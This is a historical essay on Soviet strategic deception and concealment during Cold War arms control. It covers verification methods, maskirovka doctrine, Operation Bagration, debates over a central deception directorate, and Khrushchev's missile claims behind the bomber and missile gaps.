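# Soviet strategic deception and concealment during Cold War arms control

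## Arms control, verification and the sources for this history

Between the mid-1950s and its collapse in 1991, the Soviet Union negotiated and joined a series of agreements to limit weapons, while exaggerating some of its own weapons and hiding others. Its leaders boasted of missiles they did not have, sent missiles to Cuba while denying it, built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of one treaty, and ran a vast biological weapons programme in breach of another. Soviet officers used the word maskirovka for everything from camouflage netting to false official statements. Maskirovka combines denial, which means keeping true information from an opponent, with deception, which means leading the opponent to believe something false.

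Arms control was an effort to limit the military competition by agreement while it continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022) summarizes a long American debate over its value. Supporters think it promotes transparency, eases military planning, limits forces and guards against surprise. Critics think agreements restrain adversaries too little and American forces too much. On either view, a limit's value depends on whether the other side keeps it, since a government that alone stopped building weapons could end up worse off than with no agreement.

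Arms control therefore needs verification. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that when checking is weak, a party that expects to escape notice has less reason to comply, a party that fears cheating by others has a reason to cheat first, and other parties are less likely to respond to cheating in time. This reasoning applies only if governments recognise that checking is weak. If they overrate their ability to detect violations, they may sign and relax, and deception then benefits the violator most. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), in *Verification*, a study by two Soviet foreign ministry officials for a United Nations institute, set a standard short of certainty, which was that checking should at least make a violation unprofitable in military, political and economic terms.

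### Ways of checking, and ways of reassuring

National technical means, the least intrusive method of verification, are a state's own satellites, radars and listening stations, which it uses to check on others without entering their territory. For example, American satellites photographed Soviet missile silos, and Washington counted launchers from the pictures. The method fails if the other side hides its weapons under netting, so in Article XII of the 1972 *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* each party promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or use deliberate concealment to impede them.

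On-site inspection is a check by foreign or international inspectors at the facility itself. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* explains that, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors took up permanent posts at a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Baker describes teams of thirty who lived nearby, watched the perimeter and examined what came out through designated exits, using an X-ray scanner where necessary, but did not go into the plant.

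A confidence-building measure is a declaration, visit or notice meant to lower suspicion, usually without a way to test its truth. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five states agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres in Europe involving more than 25,000 troops. A government that distrusts what another government tells it can respond with a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest or request, often delivered in private. On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors in Moscow delivered one about the Soviet biological weapons programme, which their governments kept from the public.

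In reassurance, one state tries to convince another that it is not preparing a threat. An army that invites foreign officers to watch its autumn exercise is trying to show its neighbours that the exercise is not cover for an invasion. How much they should believe this depends on how much the gesture would hamper a state that did plan to invade. A costly signal is an act that would weaken a state with hostile plans too much for it to imitate, such as destroying a whole class of its missiles in front of the other side's inspectors (though the loss matters less if other missiles can reach the same targets). Cheap talk is the opposite, a statement that anyone can make without giving anything up. A government with a secret germ-weapons plant can announce that it has none as easily as a government that is telling the truth. A later section uses probabilities to consider how much such an announcement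 should change a listener's beliefs.

### An open state and a closed one

The United States was the more open of the two sides. A Soviet analyst could learn a good deal about American forces from budgets, newspapers and congressional hearings. Little more than a week after the Stockholm conference on European security reached agreement in 1986, the head of the US delegation discussed it at a hearing in Washington. The transcript, the Helsinki Commission's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence and Security Building Measures* (1986), is public. Soviet officials collected such material. Vitaly Katayev, who handled arms questions for the Communist Party's Central Committee, kept a folder on US budget funding from 1985 to 1991 for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007) lists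 the folder alongside a 1986 speech by the deputy director of the CIA.

No American could have compiled a comparable folder from Soviet publications. For most of the Cold War, the Soviet government published a single, implausible figure for defence spending each year. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an essay on intelligence in the 1950s, describes a country where soldiers were everywhere but their bases, deployed weapons and supporting industry were almost invisible. Outsiders got glimpses at events the authorities controlled, above all the May Day parade. Police surveillance made it hard to recruit human sources.

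In March 1928 Soviet diplomats proposed on-site checks wherever there was well-founded suspicion of a breach. American negotiators at the time had instructions to refuse inspection by foreigners, as Kokeyev and Androsov point out. After 1945 the positions reversed, and the two sides disagreed over whether disarmament or control should come first. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, and inspection without disarmament looked like espionage to Moscow. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed mutual aerial photography, known as "open skies". The Soviet government rejected it, arguing that the pictures would help American bombers find their targets and so make a disarming first strike possible. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev offered inspectors free access to everything, but only after general and complete disarmament.

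The same dispute troubled the talks on a nuclear test ban, which opened in October 1958. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors, while the Soviet side held that instruments outside its borders were enough, according to *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) from ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* adds that Moscow wanted the treaty first and verification afterwards, and that the talks collapsed for the rest of Eisenhower's term after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. The flight supported the Soviet argument that the West wanted to spy. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by excluding underground explosions, the hardest kind to tell from earthquakes at a distance.

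Kokeyev and Androsov were defending their own ministry, but the fear they describe was reasonable, since the weaker side loses more when its opponent can see its forces. But refusing inspection is as useful to a state hiding a violation as to one hiding weakness, and outsiders had little means of telling which they faced. The two officials themselves call the policy an anachronism once the superpowers had reached rough parity around 1970. They concede that Soviet words and deeds did not match, and that this damaged trust in Soviet proposals.

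### The change of 1986 and 1987

An earlier, smaller opening was the 1976 US-Soviet treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which provided for access to explosion sites, though neither side had ratified it. The main change came under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985. In January 1986 he proposed a disarmament programme that accepted on-site inspection alongside national technical means. That summer Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet ambassador at the Stockholm conference, told delegates that his country would not refuse inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks* (1986) reported this as a surprise that could affect other negotiations. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, then came to Stockholm to accept aerial inspection. Gorbachev, his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and Grinevsky had overridden opposition from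 the KGB and the military.

The delegates adopted the Stockholm Document on 22 September 1986, after stopping the conference clock on the 19th to meet their deadline. The text, published in the U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, introduced tightly limited inspections. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the host had to answer within 24 hours and admit the team within 36. The team could have at most four members and had to finish within 48 hours. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and hosts could keep inspectors away from sensitive points. Lars Erik Lundin, in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, argues that so few inspections mattered less for preventing a surprise attack than as a breakthrough in principle. He also recalls that military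 establishments in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, had resisted them.

The missile talks went further, and on 4 March 1987 the United States tabled a draft treaty with a comprehensive verification scheme, according to *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021), an account of the negotiations. By July the Soviet side had agreed in principle to exchange data, let observers watch missiles being destroyed and admit inspectors. Gorbachev and Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. The new openness did not extend to biological weapons, and the Soviet Union continued its secret programme to develop them.

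### The agreements

The cases in the following sections turn on ten agreements.

| Agreement | Dates | What it covered | How states were to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | November 1958 to September 1961 | Informal pause in nuclear tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | No agreed checks; each side relied on its own instruments |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Signed August 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | No provisions in the treaty; national technical means in practice |
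| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Opened for signature April 1972, in force March 1975 | Ban on biological weapons | No inspections; members may consult, or complain to the UN Security Council |
| ABM Treaty | Signed May 1972 | Defences against ballistic missiles, and the radars that could support them | National technical means; a joint commission for disputes |
| SALT I interim agreement | Signed May 1972 | Freeze on launchers for long-range ballistic missiles | As for the ABM Treaty |
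| SALT II | Signed June 1979, never ratified | Ceilings on long-range missile launchers and bombers | National technical means, with counting rules and agreed figures |
| INF Treaty | Signed December 1987 | Elimination of ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Data exchange, short-notice inspections, resident inspectors |
| CFE Treaty | Signed November 1990 | Ceilings on tanks, artillery, aircraft and other conventional arms in Europe | Data exchange and on-site inspection |
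| START I | Signed July 1991 | Cuts in long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | Data exchange, on-site inspection, shared missile-test data |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | Opened for signature January 1993, in force April 1997 | Ban on chemical weapons | Declarations; inspections by an international body, some at short notice on a member's demand |

Governments' ability to check compliance shaped what they agreed to limit. SALT I restricted launchers because satellites could photograph silos but could not count spare missiles in a warehouse. The BWC is the exception among the treaties listed here, a total ban that gave members no right to inspect one another. Across a wider set of agreements, however, a lack of oversight is common. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, reviewed 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021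 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight of any kind.

The record on nuclear treaties looks fairly good. Baker reports that observers widely believe both superpowers mostly complied with their arms limitation treaties, and knows of no major failure in the INF and START inspection systems. But a violation that nobody found would not appear in this record.

### Where the evidence comes from

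Declassified American intelligence estimates provide the fullest running account of Soviet forces, but they were sometimes badly wrong. At an air display in 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers took them for at least twenty and inferred a force of up to forty. The CIA essay traces a series of overestimates, which lasted until the end of 1957, to that display. The Soviet Union built fewer than a hundred Bisons in all. An estimate of March 1956, reprinted with the essay, included the warning that "current evidence is incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary". Analysts filled the gaps with judgments about what Soviet leaders would think they needed. Such estimates are good evidence of what Washington believed on a given date, but other evidence is needed to establish what forces the Soviet Union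 had.

The Katayev papers come from the Soviet side. Katayev designed missile systems in Dnepropetrovsk before he joined the Central Committee's defence industry department in 1974. There he belonged to a working group known as the Five, where the defence and foreign ministries, the KGB, the military-industrial commission and the Central Committee staff settled Soviet negotiating positions. He died in 2001, and the Hoover Institution in California acquired his papers, which fill twenty boxes, the next year. They include his diaries, directives to delegations and a Central Committee resolution of March 1990 on dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar. Porfirenko also lists notes of the ambassadors' meeting of 14 May 1990, a paper on the cause of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and proposals from April 1987 on how to dismiss American charges that the Soviet Union was breaking the ABM Treaty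 and SALT II.

Katayev's papers give historians a rare close view of Soviet decisions on arms control as officials were making them. But the collection comes from one official, who specialized in missiles rather than biological weapons. It is most extensive for 1986 to 1991, and many items are drafts without a date or signature. A memorandum to the Central Committee also shows only what its drafters chose to tell their superiors, which in such a secretive system could be much less than they knew.

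Historians depend heavily on defectors and emigrants for what happened inside the biological weapons programme. The most important are Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992 after serving as a deputy head of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that did much of the secret work. They described things that satellites could not photograph, but each knew his own part of the system best and depended on a host country with an interest in the story. Soviet security officers also prepared cover stories, or "legends", for a facility's own staff as well as for outsiders, so an honest witness may repeat a falsehood without knowing it.

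Memoirs by politicians and negotiators pose a more familiar problem, because these people wrote late and had reputations to protect. Officials writing at the time could also mislead, knowingly or not. Kokeyev and Androsov may well have believed their 1990 assurance that the new foreign policy had ended the difference between words and deeds, but Soviet institutes were still working on biological weapons.

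Most Soviet military files on biological weapons remain closed. Documents are scarcest for the Defence Ministry's own laboratories, where historians have few orders or production records to check witnesses' memories against.

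## Maskirovka: the doctrine and who ran it

Soviet officers wrote openly about maskirovka as a branch of military science, and did so much more from the early 1970s. Automatic Ballpoint's *The Mask of the Bear* (2010), an essay on a history blog, gives their official definition in translation. It describes measures "directed to mislead the enemy regarding the presence and disposition of forces", as well as their readiness, operations and commanders' plans. The stated purposes include achieving surprise and helping the forces survive, so much of what the term covered was the ordinary caution of an army that expected to be attacked.

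### Four methods and three levels

Pirnie's *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II* (1985), a study for the US Army's Center of Military History, takes four methods of maskirovka from the Red Army's 1939 regulations. Concealment keeps forces out of sight, by camouflage, night marches or radio silence. Simulation creates the appearance of forces that do not exist, with dummy tanks, engine noise from loudspeakers or false radio traffic. A demonstration uses real troops to draw attention to the wrong place. In January 1942, for example, the 20th Army opened an offensive north-west of Moscow by shelling a sector away from its main attack. Disinformation plants false reports, as when army newspapers ran articles about defence in the weeks before the Stalingrad counter-offensive. Concealment is a form of denial and the other three are forms of deception, but commanders combined them because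 the enemy would go looking for an army that vanished from one place and did not appear in another.

Soviet texts distinguished three levels of maskirovka. Units from the battalion to the division practised tactical maskirovka, mostly by concealment. Armies and fronts (groups of armies) made operational plans to hide or misrepresent an offensive. The Supreme High Command and the General Staff handled the strategic level, which aimed to mislead the enemy about a whole campaign. Beaumont (1982), in *Maskirovka*, a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, quotes two Soviet authors who stressed that the levels depend on one another. A regiment careless with its lights and radios can give away the plan of the whole front. Beaumont adds that Soviet planners wanted every false sign to be plausible, meaning it had to fit both Soviet doctrine and the enemy's existing expectations.

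### Operation Bagration

In the summer of 1944 the General Staff planned to destroy Army Group Centre, the German forces holding Belorussia. For the attack, Operation Bagration, seven more armies had to assemble behind the Soviet lines without the Germans noticing.

According to Pirnie, on 3 May the staff ordered two fronts, one north of Belorussia and one south of it, to fake a build-up between 5 and 15 June. The southern front had to simulate eight or nine divisions near the Moldavian border. Its orders called for real anti-aircraft guns and fighter patrols to defend the dummy tanks and artillery, and for aerial photographs to check that the display was convincing.

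Meanwhile the 5th Guards Tank Army left the Second Ukrainian Front for Belorussia. To hide its departure, the front set up five false assembly areas for tanks and twelve for artillery, with seventeen fake fuel dumps and twelve fake ammunition stores. Soldiers made tread marks. Radio operators followed a script left by the tank army's staff, including some poorly encoded messages for the Germans to read. On 29 May the high command restricted real troop movements almost entirely to the night. It also forbade massed anti-aircraft fire at single reconnaissance planes, presumably because heavy fire would have shown that there was something to protect.

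German intelligence predicted in early May that the main blow would fall in the Balkans and that Army Group Centre's sector would stay quiet. On 20 May Hitler moved the group's only mobile reserve, a panzer corps, to the south. Three of the group's armies then detected Soviet preparations opposite them, but in June analysts at the high command dismissed this activity as an apparent deception. They expected the main effort in the south until 20 June, two days before the first attacks. Soviet forces then encircled and destroyed about twenty-five divisions, some 350,000 men.

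German agents reported the mock-ups that covered the tank army's departure, and commanders on the spot correctly guessed most of the attack locations and the general timing. The scheme still worked because it encouraged Hitler's optimism and his advisers' belief that the Soviet Union was running out of men. Another elaborate display that December, at the Sandomierz bridgehead on the Vistula, only partly succeeded because the Germans could see that the bridgehead was the best place to attack from. Pirnie also drew on Soviet historians, who had some reason to credit skilful planning with victories that owed a good deal to numbers.

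### Maskirovka in peacetime

A dummy missile site built to draw enemy fire is an ordinary precaution. Mihalka (1982), in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, argues that it becomes strategic deception once two governments are bargaining over numbers of missiles, even if nobody draws attention to it, because the false count affects the bargain. He similarly argues that a country that gradually improves an anti-aircraft missile until it can hit incoming warheads need not disclose the improvement unless a treaty forbids it. On this view, the 1972 agreements changed the significance of what Soviet forces were already doing.

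Military doctrine did not prescribe a standing organisation for maskirovka. During the war each commander made his own arrangements, and for a large operation the chief of staff might set up a special group under an operations officer. After the war the General Staff remained responsible for planning maskirovka at the strategic level, and specialist officers and professors of military science studied it.

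The KGB policed much of the secrecy. Its officers worked inside military units and secret institutes and helped control who knew what. They stood by as ships' captains opened sealed orders during the 1962 deployment to Cuba (Hansen 2002, *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*), and they maintained several layers of cover story at the biological institutes. The people guarding a secret therefore often had not planned the operation and would not have to answer for it abroad.

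The most detailed description of the peacetime routine comes from Viktor Suvorov, the pen name of a Soviet military intelligence officer who defected to Britain in 1978. In *Types of Armed Services*, part of his book on the Soviet army, he describes a computer that tracked foreign reconnaissance satellites and predicted when each would pass overhead. Every army, division and regiment received a timetable listing each satellite's type and path. A unit might have orders to switch off all its radars and stop transmitting from 12.20 to 12.55, and most of its officers would not know why. A few other transmitters worked only during those minutes, to give the satellite something to record. Suvorov adds that Soviet satellites watched for units that broke the timetable, and that the commanders of those units faced severe punishment.

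He also mentions that weapons had different names for different users. The armed forces called one missile the UR-100, while the factories called it the 8-K-84, so a spy with a military document and another with a production document might not have realised they were reading about the same weapon.

Some of this is easy to believe, since satellites follow predictable orbits and any capable army would want to hide its activity while one was overhead. The bogus transmitters matter more for arms control because they could lead the other side to count radars that didn't exist, whereas switching off a real radar only withholds information.

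### The claim of a Chief Directorate

According to Suvorov, a single body ran all this. He calls it the Chief Directorate of Strategic Deception (strategic maskirovka, in Russian) and describes it as the most powerful directorate in the General Staff. He says the Soviet leadership centralised deception after Khrushchev's fall and that General Nikolai Ogarkov headed the directorate. Ogarkov sat in the Soviet delegation to the SALT talks and later became chief of the General Staff. In Suvorov's account, the directorate controlled military censorship, ran the military newspapers, supervised parades and any exercises that foreigners attended, and had to approve the construction of any barracks, pipeline or collective farm.

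Suvorov cites no sources for this, and he makes mistakes on matters that are easier to check. He presents the UR-100 as the largest Soviet strategic missile, built shortly after SALT I in violation of it. It was one of the lighter long-range missiles and entered service in the 1960s. He also treats Ogarkov's presence at the talks as significant, but a delegation discussing missiles would have needed a senior officer anyway.

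The White House's *Soviet Camouflage, Concealment and Deception* (1983), a top-secret directive from President Reagan dated 12 October, provides better support. It states as fact that a Soviet "Directorate for strategic maskirovka" existed and that many parts of the Soviet government carried out its instructions. The paragraph is marked as communications intelligence, so the claim may rest on intercepted messages rather than on Suvorov's book, published the year before. But the marking applies to the whole paragraph, which covers several other subjects, and the directive gives no evidence for the claim.

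Some such office probably existed, but its powers are much more doubtful. An organisation that had to approve every construction project in the Soviet Union would have produced an enormous amount of paperwork and many former employees, yet the case for it depends on one defector and one sentence in an American directive.

### What American officials concluded

American officials were most confident when assessing Soviet deception on the battlefield. Hansen quotes a Defense Intelligence Agency judgement from before the Cuban crisis that the Soviet army had probably used large-scale deception "more frequently and with more consistent success than any other army".

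The 1983 directive goes further, citing "several recent discoveries", many of them made by going back over intelligence from earlier years. It concludes that Soviet maskirovka had enjoyed unsuspected success and was apparently entering a new and improved phase. It is more careful on arms control, and says only that the Soviets "may be attempting" to deceive the West about the purpose of arms control policies. Reagan ordered the Director of Central Intelligence to set up a central unit of at least ten staff to coordinate work on foreign deception, along with dedicated teams at each agency that collected intelligence. He also asked for an overall assessment of Soviet deception by February 1984, so he was expanding the effort before he had a full account of the problem.

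The directive remained secret for decades, and the Federation of American Scientists (2012) described it as recently declassified. Outsiders still cannot check much of the work on which such conclusions might rest. For example, archivists in 2016 withheld a 26-page report from September 1978 on concealment and deception in Soviet strategic programmes, according to a withdrawal sheet in *Hostile Intelligence Threat*, a National Security Council staff folder at the Reagan Library.

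### One plan or many habits

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961, held the most extreme view of Soviet deception. He claimed that around 1960 the Soviet leadership had adopted a long-range plan to mislead the West, and that its public quarrel with China was staged as part of that plan. James Angleton, who ran counter-intelligence at the CIA until 1974, believed him. The theory fits badly with the events of 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops killed one another on the Ussuri river. Its supporters could answer that a deceiver would stage such splits, but that reasoning makes the theory hard to disprove. People who expect deception everywhere can also reject the truth, as Stalin did in 1941 when he took accurate reports of German preparations to invade for a Western trick.

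Some American analysts of the 1980s made a more moderate case. Mihalka saw a "clear pattern of systematic deception" in which the Soviet Union feigned strength when it was weak and parity when it was strong. He inferred this by comparing Soviet statements with Soviet deployments, and he conceded that little evidence tied either to a deception programme. On 3 October 1983, nine days before the date of Reagan's directive, a National Security Council staff member sent Mihalka's article to a colleague with a note that it seemed "quite good".

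In *Perceptions Management*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Walters (1988) argues that the Soviet government regularly spread false information as official policy. She takes a distinction between political and intelligence deception from *Soviet strategic deception* (Dailey and Parker, 1987), the proceedings of a conference at the school. Political deception targets leaders and the public through speeches, front organisations and planted articles, while intelligence deception targets analysts through what they photograph and intercept. According to Walters, the Politburo and the Central Committee set policy for political deception, and two Central Committee departments and the KGB carried it out.

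Sceptics could accept most of these facts and still doubt that there was a plan behind them. States have reason to boast when they are weak and to play down their strength when they are strong, so successive Soviet leaders could have produced Mihalka's pattern without instructions from their predecessors. The Soviet authorities also routinely hid a great deal from their own citizens. If the General Staff, the KGB and the party departments each guarded their own secrets and lied when it was convenient, the result might have looked coordinated from Washington. Beaumont raises a related doubt when he asks whether the new Soviet writing on maskirovka was "old wine in new bottles", a repackaging of an old element of Russian culture. Mihalka complains that many Americans found it easier to believe that the United States had fooled itself than that the Soviets had fooled it.

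The best evidence for coordination would be an order, written before the event, that gave several agencies parts in the same false story. One case comes close. Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak disinformation officer who left in 1968, describes in his memoirs an operation that began in 1963 as part of a Warsaw Pact programme. According to the passage Mihalka quotes, the Czechoslovak general staff fed distorted information about its army to the country's own newspapers and broadcasters. Hundreds of double agents passed matching material to Western intelligence services, and the army built false missile ramps and staged sham transfers of units to support the story. The operation was expensive and plainly coordinated, but Bittman's department never learned whether NATO believed any of it, and knew only that the Russians wanted it to continue. The episode is good evidence, as far as one defector's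 memoir can be, that Moscow sponsored joint deception campaigns, but much weaker evidence that a single design governed Soviet policy for decades.

Timing could also help to separate the two readings. Concealment that began when a treaty came into force, and covered only the weapons it limited, would look like a plan to evade the treaty. If the same netting had covered the same kinds of equipment for twenty years, habit would be the better explanation. Encrypted data from missile tests are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the engineers encrypted before the treaties and what they encrypted on missiles that no treaty covered. Cases where secrecy harmed the Soviet position, for instance by hiding proof of compliance, would also suggest habit, since a central planner would have had good reason to make an exception.

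Evidence of what Soviet negotiators knew could also help show whether the deception was centrally planned. Under a central plan, somebody in the delegation or directly above it would have known the truth and decided what the others should say, whereas if each agency kept its own secrets, negotiators might have repeated falsehoods in good faith. The Katayev papers are a natural place to look because they come from inside the group that set negotiating positions. The April 1987 proposals for rebutting American charges answered accusations that Washington had already made, which looks more like improvisation than a long-term plan. But the collection is thin for the 1970s, when Suvorov's directorate would have been most powerful.

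## Khrushchev's missile claims and the missile gap, 1955-1961

Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Communist Party, made false claims about Soviet missiles in public, and ordinary Soviet secrecy kept foreigners from checking them. This deception did not require a secret directorate. Before American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force, they had made a similar mistake about bombers.

### The bomber gap

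At the 1955 air display, ten Bison bombers seem to have passed for at least twenty. The CIA essay on the 1950s qualifies the story with "apparently", adds that the ten aircraft were probably every Bison then in existence, and cites a book by the historian Lawrence Freedman rather than a Soviet document. People often tell the story less cautiously, as a simple trick. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the transcript of a panel discussion, the historian Timothy Naftali says without hedging that the bombers flew a long loop beyond the horizon while military attachés from NATO countries stood below taking notes.

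The display was only one cause of the error. Fred Kaplan, a journalist on the same panel, explained that analysts also measured the floor space of Soviet bomber factories to estimate how many bombers they could produce. They forecast about 500 Soviet bombers by 1961, compared with about 100 American ones. CIA economists then studied Soviet production more closely and found that the factories could not be building nearly that many.

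Analysts kept their view of Soviet aims after this correction. According to Kaplan, nearly everyone in American intelligence assumed that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack. They therefore explained the missing bombers by supposing that Soviet planners had switched to missiles, and they now forecast 500 missiles instead of 500 bombers.

### What Khrushchev claimed

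Soviet leaders made missile threats before they had many missiles. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent Britain and France letters that raised the possibility of rocket attack, though no missile then in service could reach England from Soviet territory. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study by Bird and Bird, dates the start of systematic exaggeration about longer-range missiles to January 1957.

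On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS truthfully announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach the United States from Soviet soil. American analysts concluded that the missile had flown from Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka Peninsula. It was the R-7, which Western intelligence called the SS-6. On 4 October another R-7 put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit.

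Khrushchev's claims then shifted from what the rocket could do to how many he had. He bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". On 5 February 1959 he declared that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and added that this was no threat to anyone. *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, reports that a CIA paper that June accepted mass production as fact.

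In November 1958 Khrushchev had given the Western powers six months to accept a German peace treaty on his terms, which would have put their position in West Berlin at risk. His February statement therefore came during a confrontation, and any Western government weighing a fight over Berlin had to consider it. A national intelligence estimate (the agreed view of the American intelligence agencies) in the State Department's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1959–1964* described him as using missile threats freely. It predicted that Soviet leaders would press harder for concessions as their supposed missile lead grew.

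Khrushchev's son Sergei asked him at the time why he exaggerated. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles "wasn't so important" and that what mattered was American belief in Soviet power. Sergei recalled this later, but his account fits the record of Khrushchev's claims and the missiles he built.

### The force behind the claims

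Parkinson and Potter put the Soviet ICBM force at four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. The Arms Control Association counts two deployed missiles at the end of 1960. The United States, whose first ICBM became operational in September 1959, never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

The R-7 was a good rocket but a poor weapon, because it weighed more than 200 tonnes and needed massive launch pads served by rail. Its liquid oxygen boiled away, so crews could not keep it fuelled. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an estimate from September of that year, described the base at Plesetsk, in northern Russia. It estimated that the base had housing for 5,000 to 15,000 people to support a handful of launchers, and that preparing a second salvo there would take about 16 hours. It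 also inferred that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few R-7s and wait for a smaller missile. If so, Khrushchev announced mass production of ICBMs after his government had decided not to deploy large numbers of the only one it had.

The Soviet government was also short of money. Naftali has read records of the leadership's discussions from this period, which include debates about whether apartment blocks should have a fifth or a sixth floor. He says that Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to cut conventional forces, spend more on consumers and rely on missiles that would take years to arrive. Khrushchev used boasts to make up for the missing missiles in the meantime.

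The Soviet missile program fell further behind Khrushchev's claims on 24 October 1960, when the R-16, the intended successor to the R-7, exploded on its pad during preparations for its first test flight. The dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, but Moscow Radio reported that he had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into the test range, followed by three months without launches, and gradually worked out what had happened.

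### The American estimates

The size of the Soviet missile force mattered because American bombers were kept at unprotected bases. A few hundred accurate missiles might have destroyed most of them on the ground, but four could not have.

In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought it could have 500 operational missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961, a figure that the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) calls the greatest overestimate of the period. An August 1958 estimate made the dates slightly later, with 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. The CIA had made the most accurate forecast in early 1957, when, according to the historian John Prados, it predicted that the Soviet Union might have one or a few missiles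 ready in 1961.

The 1957 and 1958 estimates described what Soviet industry could produce. From early 1960 the analysts tried instead to judge what Soviet leaders would probably build, and they counted launchers as well as missiles. The services then disagreed openly, and the next estimate, in August 1960, had 36 dissenting footnotes. Parkinson and Potter and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the successive figures for 1961.

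| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 | 185 | Low end of the majority range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 at the time of the estimate | About 50 in mid-1961 | Joined the majority |
| Later count | 4 in mid-1961 | | |

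### What the U-2, Corona and Penkovsky added

The U-2 spy plane photographed the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan in August 1957, which helped establish that the R-7 was real. The flights could not show how many R-7s the Soviet Union had deployed, because they covered only part of the country and President Eisenhower halted them for sixteen months to avoid provoking Moscow. Francis Gary Powers was on his way to photograph two suspected missile bases, among other targets, when Soviet forces shot him down in May 1960. If he had completed the flight, his pictures might have shown that a new missile was replacing the R-7.

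Analysts also drew conclusions from the lack of evidence. A panel of missile engineers had expected 20 to 30 further Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August 1959 it knew of only 15, and it concluded that the programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace. In 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had seen signs of construction on that scale, but the Air Force replied that the searchers had missed it.

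Only wide coverage of the country could settle the argument. Corona, the first photographic reconnaissance satellite, returned its first film in August 1960, and that mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but by the summer of 1961 analysts had used them to identify several missile complexes, most of them in early construction, and had found many suspected sites to be empty. Still, the agencies claimed good coverage of only a little over half the areas where they most expected to find ICBMs.

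Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his British and American handlers in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM programme when he had practically none. Penkovsky also supplied thousands of pages of military documents, including a secret bulletin of the missile forces. A single agent could have been mistaken or under Soviet control, and the June estimate, drafted after his report, still allowed for 50 to 100 launchers. But his account made it easier to believe that the photographs showed no missiles because there were none there.

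### Why Gilpatric spoke

Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap favoured the United States. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and Gilpatric told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the White House was very embarrassed when McNamara let reporters know. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reports that a Republican Party newspaper then called the missile gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign".

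By the autumn the administration had reasons to publicise US military strength. Khrushchev had renewed his pressure on Berlin, and the East German authorities had walled off the western half of the city in August. Edward R. Murrow, the head of the US Information Agency, warned Gilpatric that many opinion leaders abroad thought the United States was behind the Soviet Union (Murrow, in *U.S. Public Position on our Defense Capability*). The columnist Joseph Alsop had also published the main finding of the secret September estimate within four days.

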